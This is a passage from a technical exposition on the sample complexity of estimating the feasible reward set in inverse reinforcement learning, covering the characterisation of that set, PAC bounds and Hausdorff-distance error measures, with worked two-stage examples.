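# Sample complexity of estimating the feasible reward set in inverse reinforcement learning

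## Inverse reinforcement learning and what a sample bound says

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent, called the expert, may be a person or a program. A reward function represents the goal by assigning a number to each action in each situation. It is a solution if the expert could not have done better under it. Usually a great many reward functions are solutions, so some researchers try to estimate the whole set and work out how much data this takes.

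A reward is more useful than a copy of the behaviour because it can still apply when the environment changes. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, tested this on a grid of nine cells with an obstacle in the middle that threw the agent back with probability 0.8. They copied the expert's behaviour, separately recovered a reward, and transferred both to grids where the obstacle was easier to pass through. The copied behaviour did worse the more the new grid differed from the old one, while the recovered reward still led to optimal behaviour.

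### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning models a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The task has a horizon of H stages. At each stage the agent is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. The transition probability pₕ(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s at stage h leads to state s′. This probability does not depend on how the agent reached s. The reward rₕ(s, a) is a number between −1 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state and stage. An MDP with its reward function left out is called an MDP without reward.

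For example, suppose a robot starts in a hall and chooses left or right at each of two stages. At the first stage, going left brings it to a charging dock with probability 0.9 and to a stairwell with probability 0.1, while going right brings it to each with probability 0.5. At the second stage, the two actions have the same effect. The reward is 1 for being at the dock at the second stage, 0.2 for choosing right at the first (say, because the route is shorter), and 0 otherwise. This example has S = 3 states, A = 2 actions and a horizon of H = 2.

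The value Vₕ(s) of a policy is the sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s at stage h until the end. The Q-function Qₕ(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The difference Qₕ(s, a) − Vₕ(s) is the advantage of action a, that is, the gain from departing from the policy once. A policy is optimal if no action has a positive advantage in any state at any stage.

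For the robot, going left has a Q-value of 0.9 and going right has a Q-value of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. A policy of going left has value 0.9, and going right then has an advantage of −0.2, so the policy is optimal. A policy of going right has value 0.7, and going left then has an advantage of +0.2, so that policy is suboptimal.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds optimal behaviour for a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In later work, an IRL problem is defined as an MDP without a reward, paired with the expert's policy, and any reward that makes this policy optimal is a solution.

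Suppose an observer knows all the robot's transition probabilities and knows for certain that it goes left. The rewards below all fit.

| Reward for left | Reward for right | Reward at the dock | Q-value of left | Q-value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the original reward, and the next row is the same reward halved. The row with −1 at the dock penalises the place that the original reward favours, but left is still the better action because the penalty on right is larger. The zero reward in the bottom row makes all actions equally valuable, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. This is true in any MDP, so the zero reward solves every IRL problem.

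Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions degeneracy. More observation does not remove it, since the observer in the example already knows the behaviour perfectly. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) write in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards remain feasible no matter how many demonstrations there are.

The ambiguity does harm when someone uses the reward in a different environment. Suppose the robot's left route deteriorates until it too reaches the dock only half the time. Under the original reward, the robot should now go right, which is worth 0.7, compared with 0.5 for going left. Under the reward function that rewards only going left, it should keep going left. To prove results about transfer, Metelli and colleagues had to assume that every reward that fits the expert's behavior in the old environment also fits it in the new one. They considered the assumption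 unavoidable in their setting, because watching an expert choose one action does not reveal how bad the others were.

Most earlier methods used a rule to pick one reward. Ng and Russell's heuristic prefers the reward that best separates the expert's policy from other policies, and maximum-margin methods grew from similar ideas. Maximum-entropy methods instead assume a particular probabilistic model of the expert's behaviour and fit the reward by maximum likelihood. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object that likelihood fitting tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator did often, whether or not it was a good choice. Other researchers use additional evidence, such as demonstrations in several environments, demonstrations from several experts, or human judgements comparing one behaviour with another. This evidence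 can considerably reduce the set of possible rewards, but it is not always available.

In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues instead set out to estimate the feasible set, which is the set of all bounded rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. Ng and Russell had already characterised this set before choosing a reward from it. Metelli and colleagues treated an IRL algorithm as a choice function that takes an IRL problem and returns one member of its feasible set. This let them study the error that comes from limited data without committing to a rule for choosing the reward. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) write that this approach "postpones" the choice.

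Choosing a reward can still do harm when the choice is postponed, because the feasible set contains the zero reward however accurately one estimates the set. In an experiment on 200 randomly generated problems, Metelli and colleagues drew a reward at random from the estimated set and compared the result with three ordinary selection rules. The random choice improved as data accumulated, which suggests that the estimate was getting better, but it improved more slowly than the three rules did.

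### What the learner has to find out

One can calculate the feasible set from the transition probabilities and the expert's policy. In practice, the learner (the inference algorithm) has neither and must estimate both from samples. The number of samples it needs depends partly on how it can obtain them.

A generative model is an oracle that takes a state, an action and a stage from the learner and returns a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities. In some papers the oracle also returns an action drawn from the expert's policy in that state. If the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in a given state at a given stage, one sample is enough to identify the policy there. More samples are needed if the expert randomises.

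With a forward model, the learner can only run whole episodes from the starting state. To find out what happens in the stairwell, it has to get there, which takes two episodes on average if it goes right and ten if it goes left, whereas a learner with a generative model can query the stairwell directly. Large problems may have states that hardly any policy reaches, and it would be unreasonable for a guarantee to require accuracy about those. The generative model is therefore the easier setting and a natural starting point for theory, although few real environments offer one outside a simulator. More recent work often uses a fixed dataset of expert demonstrations recorded earlier and lets the learner explore the environment through a forward model.

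### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the worst case

A finite number of random samples cannot give certainty, so theorists ask for a guarantee with two tolerances, ε and δ. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC (probably approximately correct) if its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem in a stated class. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the error is usually the value lost by following the policy the algorithm returns. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) defines the error for the feasible set as a distance between the estimated set and the true one. The sample complexity is the number of samples the algorithm collects before it stops. Under a forward model, the usual unit is the episode, which contains H transitions, so these figures are not directly comparable with counts of single transitions.

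A single probability shows how the tolerances act. Suppose the learner wants to estimate the 0.9 chance that left leads to the dock. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ after

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 185. Halving ε raises it to 738, about four times as many. Cutting δ to a tenth raises it only to 300. Accuracy is expensive and confidence is cheap, and the same pattern, 1/ε² against log(1/δ), runs through nearly all the results on IRL.

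An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm meets the PAC requirement on every problem in the class with at most a given number of samples. A lower bound applies to every possible algorithm and means that each one needs at least a given number of samples on some problem in the class. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) contains a typical lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning. For small enough ε, and for any algorithm limited to cSAH³/ε² episodes, where c is a fixed constant, there is an MDP with S states and A actions on which the algorithm fails to return an ε-optimal policy with at least some fixed probability. This MDP may differ from one algorithm to another.

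The usual way to prove a statement about every possible algorithm is to build a collection of MDPs that are almost identical but have different optimal policies. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) sets out this method as a recipe. With too few samples, the data from two of these MDPs look much the same, so an algorithm that answers correctly on one is likely to answer wrongly on the other.

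The minimax sample complexity is the number of samples the best algorithm needs on its worst problem, and it lies between the lower and upper bounds. An algorithm is minimax optimal if its upper bound matches the lower bound up to a constant or, where stated, up to logarithmic factors. For ordinary reinforcement learning with finitely many states, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the settled rate as SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For estimating the feasible set, there was at first only an upper bound. The 2021 paper ended by asking whether IRL is intrinsically harder than reinforcement learning. A year later, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studied exploration with unknown dynamics and an unknown expert policy, still listed a lower bound as future work. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved the first lower bound for the feasible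 set in 2023 and gave an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. They credit Komanduru and Honorio with an earlier lower bound for IRL, of order S log S trajectories, but it applies to identifying a single reward function from a finite set.

Papers state these results in asymptotic notation, which shows the growth rate and drops the constants. If a sample complexity is O(g), it is at most some constant times g; if it is Ω(g), it is at least some constant times g; and Θ(g) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(g), drops logarithmic factors as well. The 2017 lower bound is Ω(SAH³/ε²), so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by eight. The notation doesn't give a number of episodes, however. For the robot with ε = 0.1, the expression equals 4,800, but the actual requirement could be far above or below that, depending on the constant. The tilde can also hide the dependence on δ, which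 is often only logarithmic. Results on the feasible set generally write log(1/δ) explicitly because it is added to S, and either term may be larger.

All of this applies to the hardest problem in the class, which may not resemble the user's problem. In the robot example with its original reward, suppose the learner knows everything except q, the probability that right leads to the dock. Right is the better choice exactly when 0.2 + q exceeds 0.9, that is, when q is above 0.7. If q is 0.5, then by Hoeffding's inequality 47 samples are enough for the observed frequency to fall on the correct side of 0.7 with probability 95%. If q is 0.69, the same calculation gives 18,445. The distinction still matters at q = 0.69 when ε is 0.005, because the wrong choice is worse by 0.01, which is more than ε. A guarantee for the whole class has to cover q = 0.69, so the number of samples it requires is just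 as large for a user whose problems all resemble the q = 0.5 case.

Bounds that adapt to the particular problem are harder to obtain. Minimax-optimal algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning already existed when *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) described the problem-dependent complexity as still elusive and obtained nearly matching bounds for the special case of deterministic transitions. Some evidence suggests that adapting to the problem helps in IRL too. On a chain of six states with ten actions, an algorithm from the 2021 paper that directs its samples to the more informative states and actions came close to optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed to do better when samples were very few. The algorithm's guarantee, however,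 depends on how suboptimal each action is under one selected reward. The feasible set as a whole has no such reward, and Metelli and colleagues left open in 2023 what quantity should replace those suboptimality gaps.

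## The set of all rewards that make the expert optimal

The feasible set of an IRL problem contains every reward function with values in [−1, 1] for which

Qₕ(s, a) − Vₕ(s) ≤ 0 for every state s, action a and stage h.

Here Q and V are the Q-function and value function of the expert's policy under that reward, so the condition is that no action has a positive advantage over that policy. To test a reward, one computes the expert's values backwards from the last stage and checks that no advantage is positive.

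### The set as a list of inequalities

The condition is stricter for the actions that the expert plays, whose advantage must be exactly zero, because Vₕ(s) is the average of Qₕ(s, a) over those actions. If one of them were below the average, another would have to be above it and would have a positive advantage.

With the transition probabilities and the policy fixed, Q and V are sums of rewards weighted by probabilities, so each condition is a linear inequality in the rewards. Ng and Russell gave the original version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for tasks without a final stage and rewards that depend only on the state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it in a few lines. The current state's reward is the same for every action, so it cancels, and the expert's action only has to lead to at least as much expected future value as any other action.

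A finite-horizon example is a two-stage task that starts in state s₀. Action a₁ leads to state s₊ with probability 0.6, and action a₂ does so with probability 0.4. Otherwise the agent lands in state s₋. The agent then chooses between a₁ and a₂ once more, and the task ends. The expert always plays a₁. Metelli and colleagues built several of their 2023 counterexamples on a task with this structure.

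Nothing follows the second stage, so there the expert's choice is optimal exactly when

r₂(s₊, a₁) ≥ r₂(s₊, a₂) and r₂(s₋, a₁) ≥ r₂(s₋, a₂).

The value of each state at that stage is what the expert earns in it, so V(s₊) = r₂(s₊, a₁) and V(s₋) = r₂(s₋, a₁). At the start, the two Q-values are

Q(a₁) = r₁(a₁) + 0.6·V(s₊) + 0.4·V(s₋),

Q(a₂) = r₁(a₂) + 0.4·V(s₊) + 0.6·V(s₋).

The expert's choice is optimal when Q(a₁) is at least Q(a₂), that is, when

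r₁(a₁) − r₁(a₂) + 0.2·(V(s₊) − V(s₋)) ≥ 0.

(The definition also covers combinations that cannot occur, such as being in s₀ at the second stage. They make no difference to the calculations below.)

| r₁(a₁) | r₁(a₂) | r₂ in s₊ for a₁, a₂ | r₂ in s₋ for a₁, a₂ | Q(a₁) − Q(a₂) | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −0.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
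| 0 | 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.1 | No |

Under the reward in the third row, s₋ is a better state than s₊, but an expert who tends to end up in s₊ is still optimal. Under the reward in the bottom row, the expert's action is optimal in the start state but not in s₋, where a₂ would earn more.

|V(s₊) − V(s₋)| is at most 2, so future rewards can contribute at most 0.4 to the inequality. If the immediate reward for a₁ is at least 0.4 higher than for a₂, we can't tell from the expert's first choice which of the two later states is better. When rewards depend only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's version, the immediate rewards cancel and the inequality becomes V(s₊) ≥ V(s₋). Only the sign of the 0.2 then affects the inequality, which matters once the learner has to estimate the probabilities.

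A finite list of linear inequalities defines the feasible set, so the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Any weighted average of two feasible rewards is feasible, and so is any feasible reward scaled down towards zero. If rewards were not limited to between −1 and 1, the set would be a cone with the zero reward at its tip.

Every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the feasible sets of the A^(SH) deterministic policies together cover the whole box of possible rewards. These sets overlap only where actions tie. In the example, there are eight ways to choose between a₁ and a₂ in the three situations that can occur, and each is optimal for exactly one eighth of the box. Seeing the expert's whole policy therefore rules out seven eighths of the rewards. Adding demonstrations from less competent experts can shrink the set considerably further, according to *Inverse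 Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024).

### A formula that generates every feasible reward

The inequalities can test a reward but they don't produce one. Metelli and colleagues supplied a formula that does in 2021, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adapted it to a finite horizon. Leaving aside the limits of −1 and 1, a reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

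rₕ(s, a) = −Aₕ(s, a)·1{the expert never plays a in s at stage h} + Vₕ(s) − Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′).

The numbers Aₕ(s, a) must be zero or positive. The numbers Vₕ(s) are free, except that they are zero after the last stage. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. (*Active Exploration* prints a plus sign before the sum, but the equation it starts from gives a minus.)

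To see that every feasible reward has this form, let Vₕ(s) be the expert's value under the reward and let Aₕ(s, a) be Vₕ(s) − Qₕ(s, a), which feasibility makes non-negative. The definition of the Q-function gives

rₕ(s, a) = Qₕ(s, a) − Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′).

Replacing Qₕ(s, a) with Vₕ(s) − Aₕ(s, a) gives the formula. The factor 1{…} changes nothing, because Aₕ(s, a) is already zero for the actions the expert plays.

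For the converse, choose any allowed numbers A and V and compute r from the formula. The chosen V turns out to be the expert's value function. This is true after the last stage, where both are zero. If it is true at stage h + 1, then adding the expected next value to rₕ(s, a) cancels the sum and leaves

Qₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − Aₕ(s, a)·1{the expert never plays a in s at stage h}.

This equals Vₕ(s) for every action the expert takes, so its average over those actions is also Vₕ(s), and the claim holds at stage h. No action has a Q-value above Vₕ(s), so the expert is optimal.

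The term with A penalizes actions the expert never uses by exactly the amount the agent would lose by taking such an action once and then returning to the expert's policy. The terms with V move reward between stages without changing which policies are optimal. Over an episode they cancel in expectation, since each stage subtracts the expected value that the next one adds, and only V₁ at the starting state remains. Any policy's expected total reward is therefore V₁ at the starting state minus its expected penalties, which are zero for the expert. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which adapts the 2021 formula to varying discount factors (the weights given to later rewards), calls the V terms reward shaping through the value function.

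In the top row of the table, V(s₊) = 1, V(s₋) = 0 and the value at the start is 0.6. The penalty on a₂ is 0.1, so the formula correctly gives r₁(a₂) = −0.1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.1. If we set V(s₊) to 0 and keep the rest, the second-stage rewards become zero, and the first-stage rewards are 0.6 for a₁ and 0.5 for a₂. Each action has the same expected total as before, but the second-stage reward has moved to the first stage.

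Setting every V to zero and every A to 1 gives a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that this reward always makes the expert optimal. Constructing it requires no knowledge of the transition probabilities, because they enter the formula only through V. But it restates the policy, so transferring it to a new environment would gain nothing over copying the behaviour. Only rewards with a nonzero V could explain why the expert acts as it does, and for those the learner has to know the transition probabilities.

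The formula does not keep rewards between −1 and 1. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, treat it as a map from pairs (V, A) to rewards and aim to learn this map. They restrict both Vₕ and Aₕ to at most H − h + 1 in size, the number of stages left, and note that the rewards can then be as large as 3H. The restriction on Aₕ, which also appears in the 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues, is too tight by a factor of two for rewards in [−1, 1]. In a task with one stage, if the expert's action has reward 1 and the other has reward −1, the penalty is 2, but the restriction allows at most 1. Correcting this changes constants in the bounds but not their growth rates.

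### Only the support of the policy matters

The formula depends on the expert's policy only through its support, the set of actions the expert plays with positive probability. An optimal expert plays an action only if no other action is better, so an action played with probability 0.01 gives as much information about the reward as one played with probability 0.5.

Suppose the expert in the example plays a₁ at the start 90% of the time and a₂ the other 10%. Both actions must then have zero advantage, and the inequality at the start becomes an equation:

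r₁(a₁) − r₁(a₂) + 0.2·(V(s₊) − V(s₋)) = 0.

An even split gives the same equation as the 90:10 split because we assume the expert is perfectly optimal. Under the common alternative of a Boltzmann-rational expert, who plays better actions more often but not always, the 90:10 split would be evidence that a₁ is better. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) remark that different assumptions about the expert lead to different sets of rewards for the same policy.

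The dimension of the set also depends on how many actions the expert plays. With a deterministic expert, the formula has one free V for each state and stage and one free A for each action not played there. This gives SAH free numbers, as many as the reward function has, so the set has volume. Each further action the expert plays at a state and stage removes one free A and lowers the dimension by one. If the expert randomises over all actions everywhere, only the SH values of V remain free.

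A learner who misses a rare action will thus get a set of the wrong dimension. If the expert plays a₂ one time in a thousand, the learner needs about 3,000 observations in that state for a 95% chance of seeing it. Results for randomising experts therefore often assume a minimum probability for every action the expert plays.

### Optimal everywhere or optimal from the start

The definition at the start of this section requires the expert to be optimal in every state at every stage, including states it never reaches. This requirement is common in work on IRL, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is stronger than the standard notion of an optimal policy. Under the alternative definition, a reward is feasible when no policy has a higher expected total reward from the starting state than the expert does. Lazzati and colleagues proposed this for learning from fixed datasets, where no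 number of expert demonstrations can show what the expert would do in a state it never visits.

Every reward that is feasible under the stricter definition is also feasible by total return. The two sets coincide when the expert visits every state at every stage with positive probability. They differ if we change the example so that a₁ always leads to s₊, while a₂ still leads to s₋ with probability 0.6. The expert then never visits s₋. Suppose the reward is 0 in the first stage and 1 in s₊ for either action, and in s₋ it is 0 for a₁ and 0.5 for a₂. The expert's total return is 1, the highest possible, so the reward is feasible by total return. It is not feasible under the stricter definition, because the expert's policy prescribes a₁ in s₋, where a₂ gives a higher reward.

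The definition by total return doesn't constrain the expert's choices in unvisited states, but the rewards there still affect feasibility. Suppose the reward is only 0.5 for either action in s₊ and 1 for a₂ in s₋. Playing a₂ twice then earns 0.4·0.5 + 0.6·1 = 0.8 on average, against 0.5 for the expert, so the reward is infeasible. To detect this, the test has to use the best achievable value in s₋. The expert's policy has value 0 there, and using that value would make a₂ look worse than the expert's action at the start. Lazzati and colleagues therefore state the inequalities only for the states that the expert visits, but in terms of optimal Q-values.

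Which definition is better depends on the data and the purpose. If the reward only has to produce a good policy in the same environment, it doesn't matter which actions are optimal under it in states that policy never visits. But if the learner can ask the expert what it would do in any state, using the looser definition discards some of the answers. In the changed example, the looser definition includes a reward that makes a₂ better than a₁ in s₋, even when the expert has said it would play a₁ there. That would matter in a new environment where a₁ sometimes led to s₋.

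The bounds for the two sets are not interchangeable either, because an accurate estimate of one set can be a poor estimate of the other. If the reward is 1 for both actions in s₊, and −1 for a₁ and 1 for a₂ in s₋, it is feasible by total return, but at least one of its entries must change by 1 or more to meet the stricter definition.

The 2021 upper bound uses the stricter definition, as do the exploration results in *Active Exploration* and the bounds of Zhao and colleagues for fixed datasets and for exploration. Metelli and colleagues also used it in 2023 when they proved matching upper and lower bounds for a generative model. Lazzati and colleagues instead use total return as the criterion in their bounds for fixed datasets and in their proof that the set cannot be learned efficiently in large state spaces.

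## Measuring the error between two sets of rewards

Once a learner has estimates of the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, it can put them into the inequalities that define the feasible set. This gives an estimated set R̂, which usually differs from the true set R. Measuring the difference takes a distance between sets, which in turn needs an inner distance, a way to compare two single rewards. The simplest inner distance is the largest gap between corresponding entries:

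d(r, r̂) = max |rₕ(s, a) − r̂ₕ(s, a)| over all states s, actions a and stages h.

### Missing and spurious rewards

The estimated set may lack some rewards that belong to the true set, and it may contain others that do not belong there. Each kind of mistake has its own worst case:

missing error = the largest distance from a reward in R to the nearest reward in R̂,

spurious error = the largest distance from a reward in R̂ to the nearest reward in R.

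The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these two numbers. (A nearest reward always exists because the feasible set contains its own boundary, which Lazzati and colleagues deduce from the fact that its inequalities allow equality.)

A learner could make either error zero without any data. It could avoid missing any rewards by returning every reward between −1 and 1. Metelli and colleagues added a second condition to their 2021 criterion to rule this out. The learner could also avoid spurious rewards by returning only the zero reward, which solves every IRL problem.

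The zero reward also limits the Hausdorff distance between two feasible sets to at most 1, because it belongs to both sets and no reward has an entry more than 1 away from it. The 2023 definition of a PAC algorithm allows any ε up to 2, but the accuracy requirement is trivially met when ε is 1 or more.

Consider again the two-stage example in which a₁ leads from the start to s₊ with probability 0.6, a₂ does so with probability 0.4, and the expert always plays a₁. Suppose the learner knows everything except the 0.6, which it estimates as 0.5. The second-stage inequalities are then correct. The true condition at the start is

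r₁(a₁) − r₁(a₂) + 0.2·(V(s₊) − V(s₋)) ≥ 0,

and the estimated condition has 0.1 in place of 0.2.

The missing error is largest for a true reward with V(s₊) = 1, V(s₋) = −1 and r₁(a₁) lower than r₁(a₂) by 0.4. This reward meets the true condition exactly but falls short of the estimated one by 0.2. V(s₊) and V(s₋) are already as far apart as they can be, so only the immediate rewards can make up the shortfall. Raising r₁(a₁) and lowering r₁(a₂) by 0.1 each is enough, so the missing error is 0.1.

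The spurious error is largest for an estimated reward with V(s₊) = −1, V(s₋) = 1, r₁(a₁) = 1 and r₁(a₂) = 0.8. This is the worst case because the shortfall would be smaller if the values of s₊ and s₋ were closer together, and there would be more room to correct it if r₁(a₁) were below 1. The reward meets the estimated condition exactly but misses the true one by 0.2. Since r₁(a₁) is already at its upper limit, it can't be raised to reduce this shortfall. Lowering r₁(a₂) by t reduces the shortfall by t, and moving V(s₊) up and V(s₋) down by t each reduces it by another 0.4t. The shortfall disappears when 1.4t = 0.2, so t = 1/7. The spurious error and the Hausdorff distance are therefore both 1/7, or about 0.14.

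The two errors can differ much more if the learner is wrong about the expert's actions. Suppose the learner knows all the transition probabilities but has never seen the expert play a₂ at the start, which it occasionally does. The true condition is now an equation, while the learner's is still an inequality. Every true reward satisfies the inequality, so the missing error is zero. But the estimated set also contains the reward with r₁(a₁) = 1, r₁(a₂) = −1, V(s₊) = 1 and V(s₋) = −1, under which a₁ is better by 2.4. Each of these four entries has to move to 0 before the actions tie, so the spurious error is 1, the largest possible. Metelli and colleagues described this asymmetry in 2021. In estimating the policy, the learner can avoid missing rewards by identifying one of the expert's actions in each state, but it must identify all of them to avoid spurious rewards.

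Kim and colleagues bound only the spurious error, which is the distance from the estimated set to the true one. Their bound is a constant times the largest amount by which the optimal expert falls short under any reward in the estimated set. They use Hoffman's bound, a general result that the distance to the solutions of a system of linear inequalities is at most a constant times the largest violation. In the two-stage example, a violation of 0.2 corresponded to a distance of 1/7. The constant depends on the environment, and they prove only that it exists.

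### What a gap between rewards costs

Metelli and colleagues also consider two inner distances that, unlike the largest entrywise gap, relate directly to decisions. Both are computed with the true transition probabilities. One is the largest gap between the optimal Q-functions of the two rewards. The other is the most value, in any state at any stage, that a policy optimal under the recovered reward r̂ can lose when r is the true reward.

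The table compares these distances in the two-stage example. The true reward is 0.1 for a₂ at the start, 1 for either action in s₊, and 0 otherwise.

| Recovered reward | Largest entrywise gap | Gap in optimal Q-values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Every entry lowered by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reward for a₂ at the start raised to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Zero reward | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

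Halving the reward changes its entries a great deal but does not change the optimal policies. A much smaller change to one entry makes a₂ look better than a₁, and choosing a₂ reduces the value by 0.1.

Suppose no entry of r̂ differs from r by more than ε. Any fixed policy collects at most H rewards, so its value under r̂ is within Hε of its value under r. The best achievable value is a maximum over policies, so it can't move by more than Hε either. This gives the first conversion:

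gap in optimal Q-values ≤ H · (largest entrywise gap).

Lowering every entry by 0.2 in the table attains this bound, since H = 2.

For the loss, let π be optimal under r and π̂ optimal under r̂. Switching from r to r̂ lowers the value of π by at most Hε. Under r̂, π̂ is at least as good as π. Switching back to r lowers the value of π̂ by at most another Hε. Therefore

loss ≤ 2H · (largest entrywise gap).

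No smaller factor works in general. If the right action has a reward 2ε higher than the wrong one at every stage, errors of ε in opposite directions make their estimated rewards equal, and a policy that always takes the wrong action loses 2Hε over the H stages.

The last conversion starts from a gap of at most η in the optimal Q-values. The action that looks best under r̂ has a Q-value under r that is at most η lower than it appears, and the truly best action has one at most η higher. The apparent best is thus worse than the true best by at most 2η. The agent can make such a mistake at each of H stages, which gives

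loss ≤ 2H · (gap in optimal Q-values).

Converting directly from entries to loss is better than going through Q-values, which would give a factor of 2H². All three conversions also hold for the Hausdorff distance, because one can match each reward with the entrywise nearest reward in the other set and apply the conversion to that pair. An algorithm that is (ε, δ)-PAC for the entrywise gap is therefore (Hε, δ)-PAC for Q-values and (2Hε, δ)-PAC for the loss. Metelli and colleagues give this as their reason for focusing on the entrywise gap.

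A bound on the gap in optimal Q-values also bounds the gap in reward entries. Each entry is its optimal Q-value minus the expected optimal value of the next state, so if the Q-values differ by at most η, the entries differ by at most 2η. A bound on the loss does not bound the gap in entries in this way, as the halved reward shows.

The loss is too weak to be useful for comparing whole sets. Suppose the learner knows which actions the expert plays but nothing about the transitions. Its estimated set still contains the reward that gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others. Only the expert's actions are optimal under this reward, and they are also optimal under every true reward, so it matches every reward in R with no loss. In the other direction, the true set contains the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, so it matches every reward in R̂ with no loss. The Hausdorff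 distance built on the loss is therefore zero before the learner has sampled a single transition. The entrywise gap avoids this problem, but it weights all states equally, even those that hardly any policy reaches, so results for learning from episodes use distances weighted by visits.

### A chosen pair or every reward at once

The first sample bounds for the feasible set used a weaker criterion than the Hausdorff distance. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues took one reference reward from the true set, such as the expert's actual reward, and one from the estimated set, such as the output of an IRL algorithm. They required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each have a counterpart in the other set whose optimal Q-function was within ε of its own in the environment where the reward would be used. A guarantee on the Hausdorff distance covers all rewards in both sets simultaneously, so it implies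 the corresponding guarantee for any pair.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states its conditions for each reward in the true set and each reward in the estimated set, and compares them to "recall" and "precision". As written, the conditions cover every reward, but Metelli and colleagues classed the criterion in 2023 with those that use a reference pair. The analysis fits that description because its confidence intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which controls the error for one fixed value function at a time. The criterion also measures loss, so the two rewards from the argument above satisfy it as soon as the learner knows the expert's actions. Because the paper allows only non-negative rewards, this requires adding 1 to the reward that has negative entries.

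The error can be much larger over all rewards than for a single reward. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner draws 1,000 samples. If the value function is chosen in advance to be 1 in half of the states and −1 in the other half, the learner's estimate of the expected next value is typically off by about 0.025. If the value function is instead chosen after seeing the samples, with 1 wherever the learner has overestimated the probability and −1 wherever it has underestimated it, the error is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, typically about 0.25. The Hausdorff distance accounts for this worst case, and the extra error grows with the number of states.

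A reward that an algorithm selects from the estimated set depends on the samples, and so does its value function. A bound for a value function chosen in advance therefore does not automatically apply to the selected reward's value function. So the weaker criterion may not be enough even for someone who cares only about the expert's actual reward, which is fixed but unknown.

### From errors in the model to errors in the set

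An accurate estimate of the transitions and the policy would be of little use if the feasible set could still be far off. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues ruled this out for the entrywise gap. For each state, action and stage, let the support error be 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert plays that action and 0 otherwise. Let the L1 transition error be the sum of |pₕ(s′ | s, a) − p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a)| over next states s′, where p̂ is the estimate of p. Define

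ρ = max (H − h + 1) · (support error + L1 transition error),

with the maximum over all states, actions and stages. The theorem is that

Hausdorff distance between R and R̂ ≤ 2ρ / (1 + ρ).

The right-hand side is at most 2ρ, so the set changes by at most a constant times the change in the problem. This is Lipschitz continuity. The factor H − h + 1 is the number of stages left, so errors at earlier stages get more weight.

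If there is any support error, the proof is immediate: ρ is then at least 1, the bound is at least 1, and the Hausdorff distance never exceeds 1. (The published proof handles support errors with the limit on penalties that is too tight by a factor of two. This shortcut shows that the theorem holds anyway.)

Now suppose the learner has identified the expert's actions correctly, and take any true reward r. The formula for feasible rewards expresses it through the expert's values V and the penalties A on unplayed actions. Keep V and A but replace the true transition probabilities with the estimated ones. This gives a new reward r̃ under which the expert is optimal in the estimated problem. The entries change by

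r̃ₕ(s, a) − rₕ(s, a) = Σ (pₕ(s′ | s, a) − p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a)) Vₕ₊₁(s′).

Let e be the largest magnitude among these changes. Since no value at stage h + 1 exceeds H − h in magnitude, e is at most ρ.

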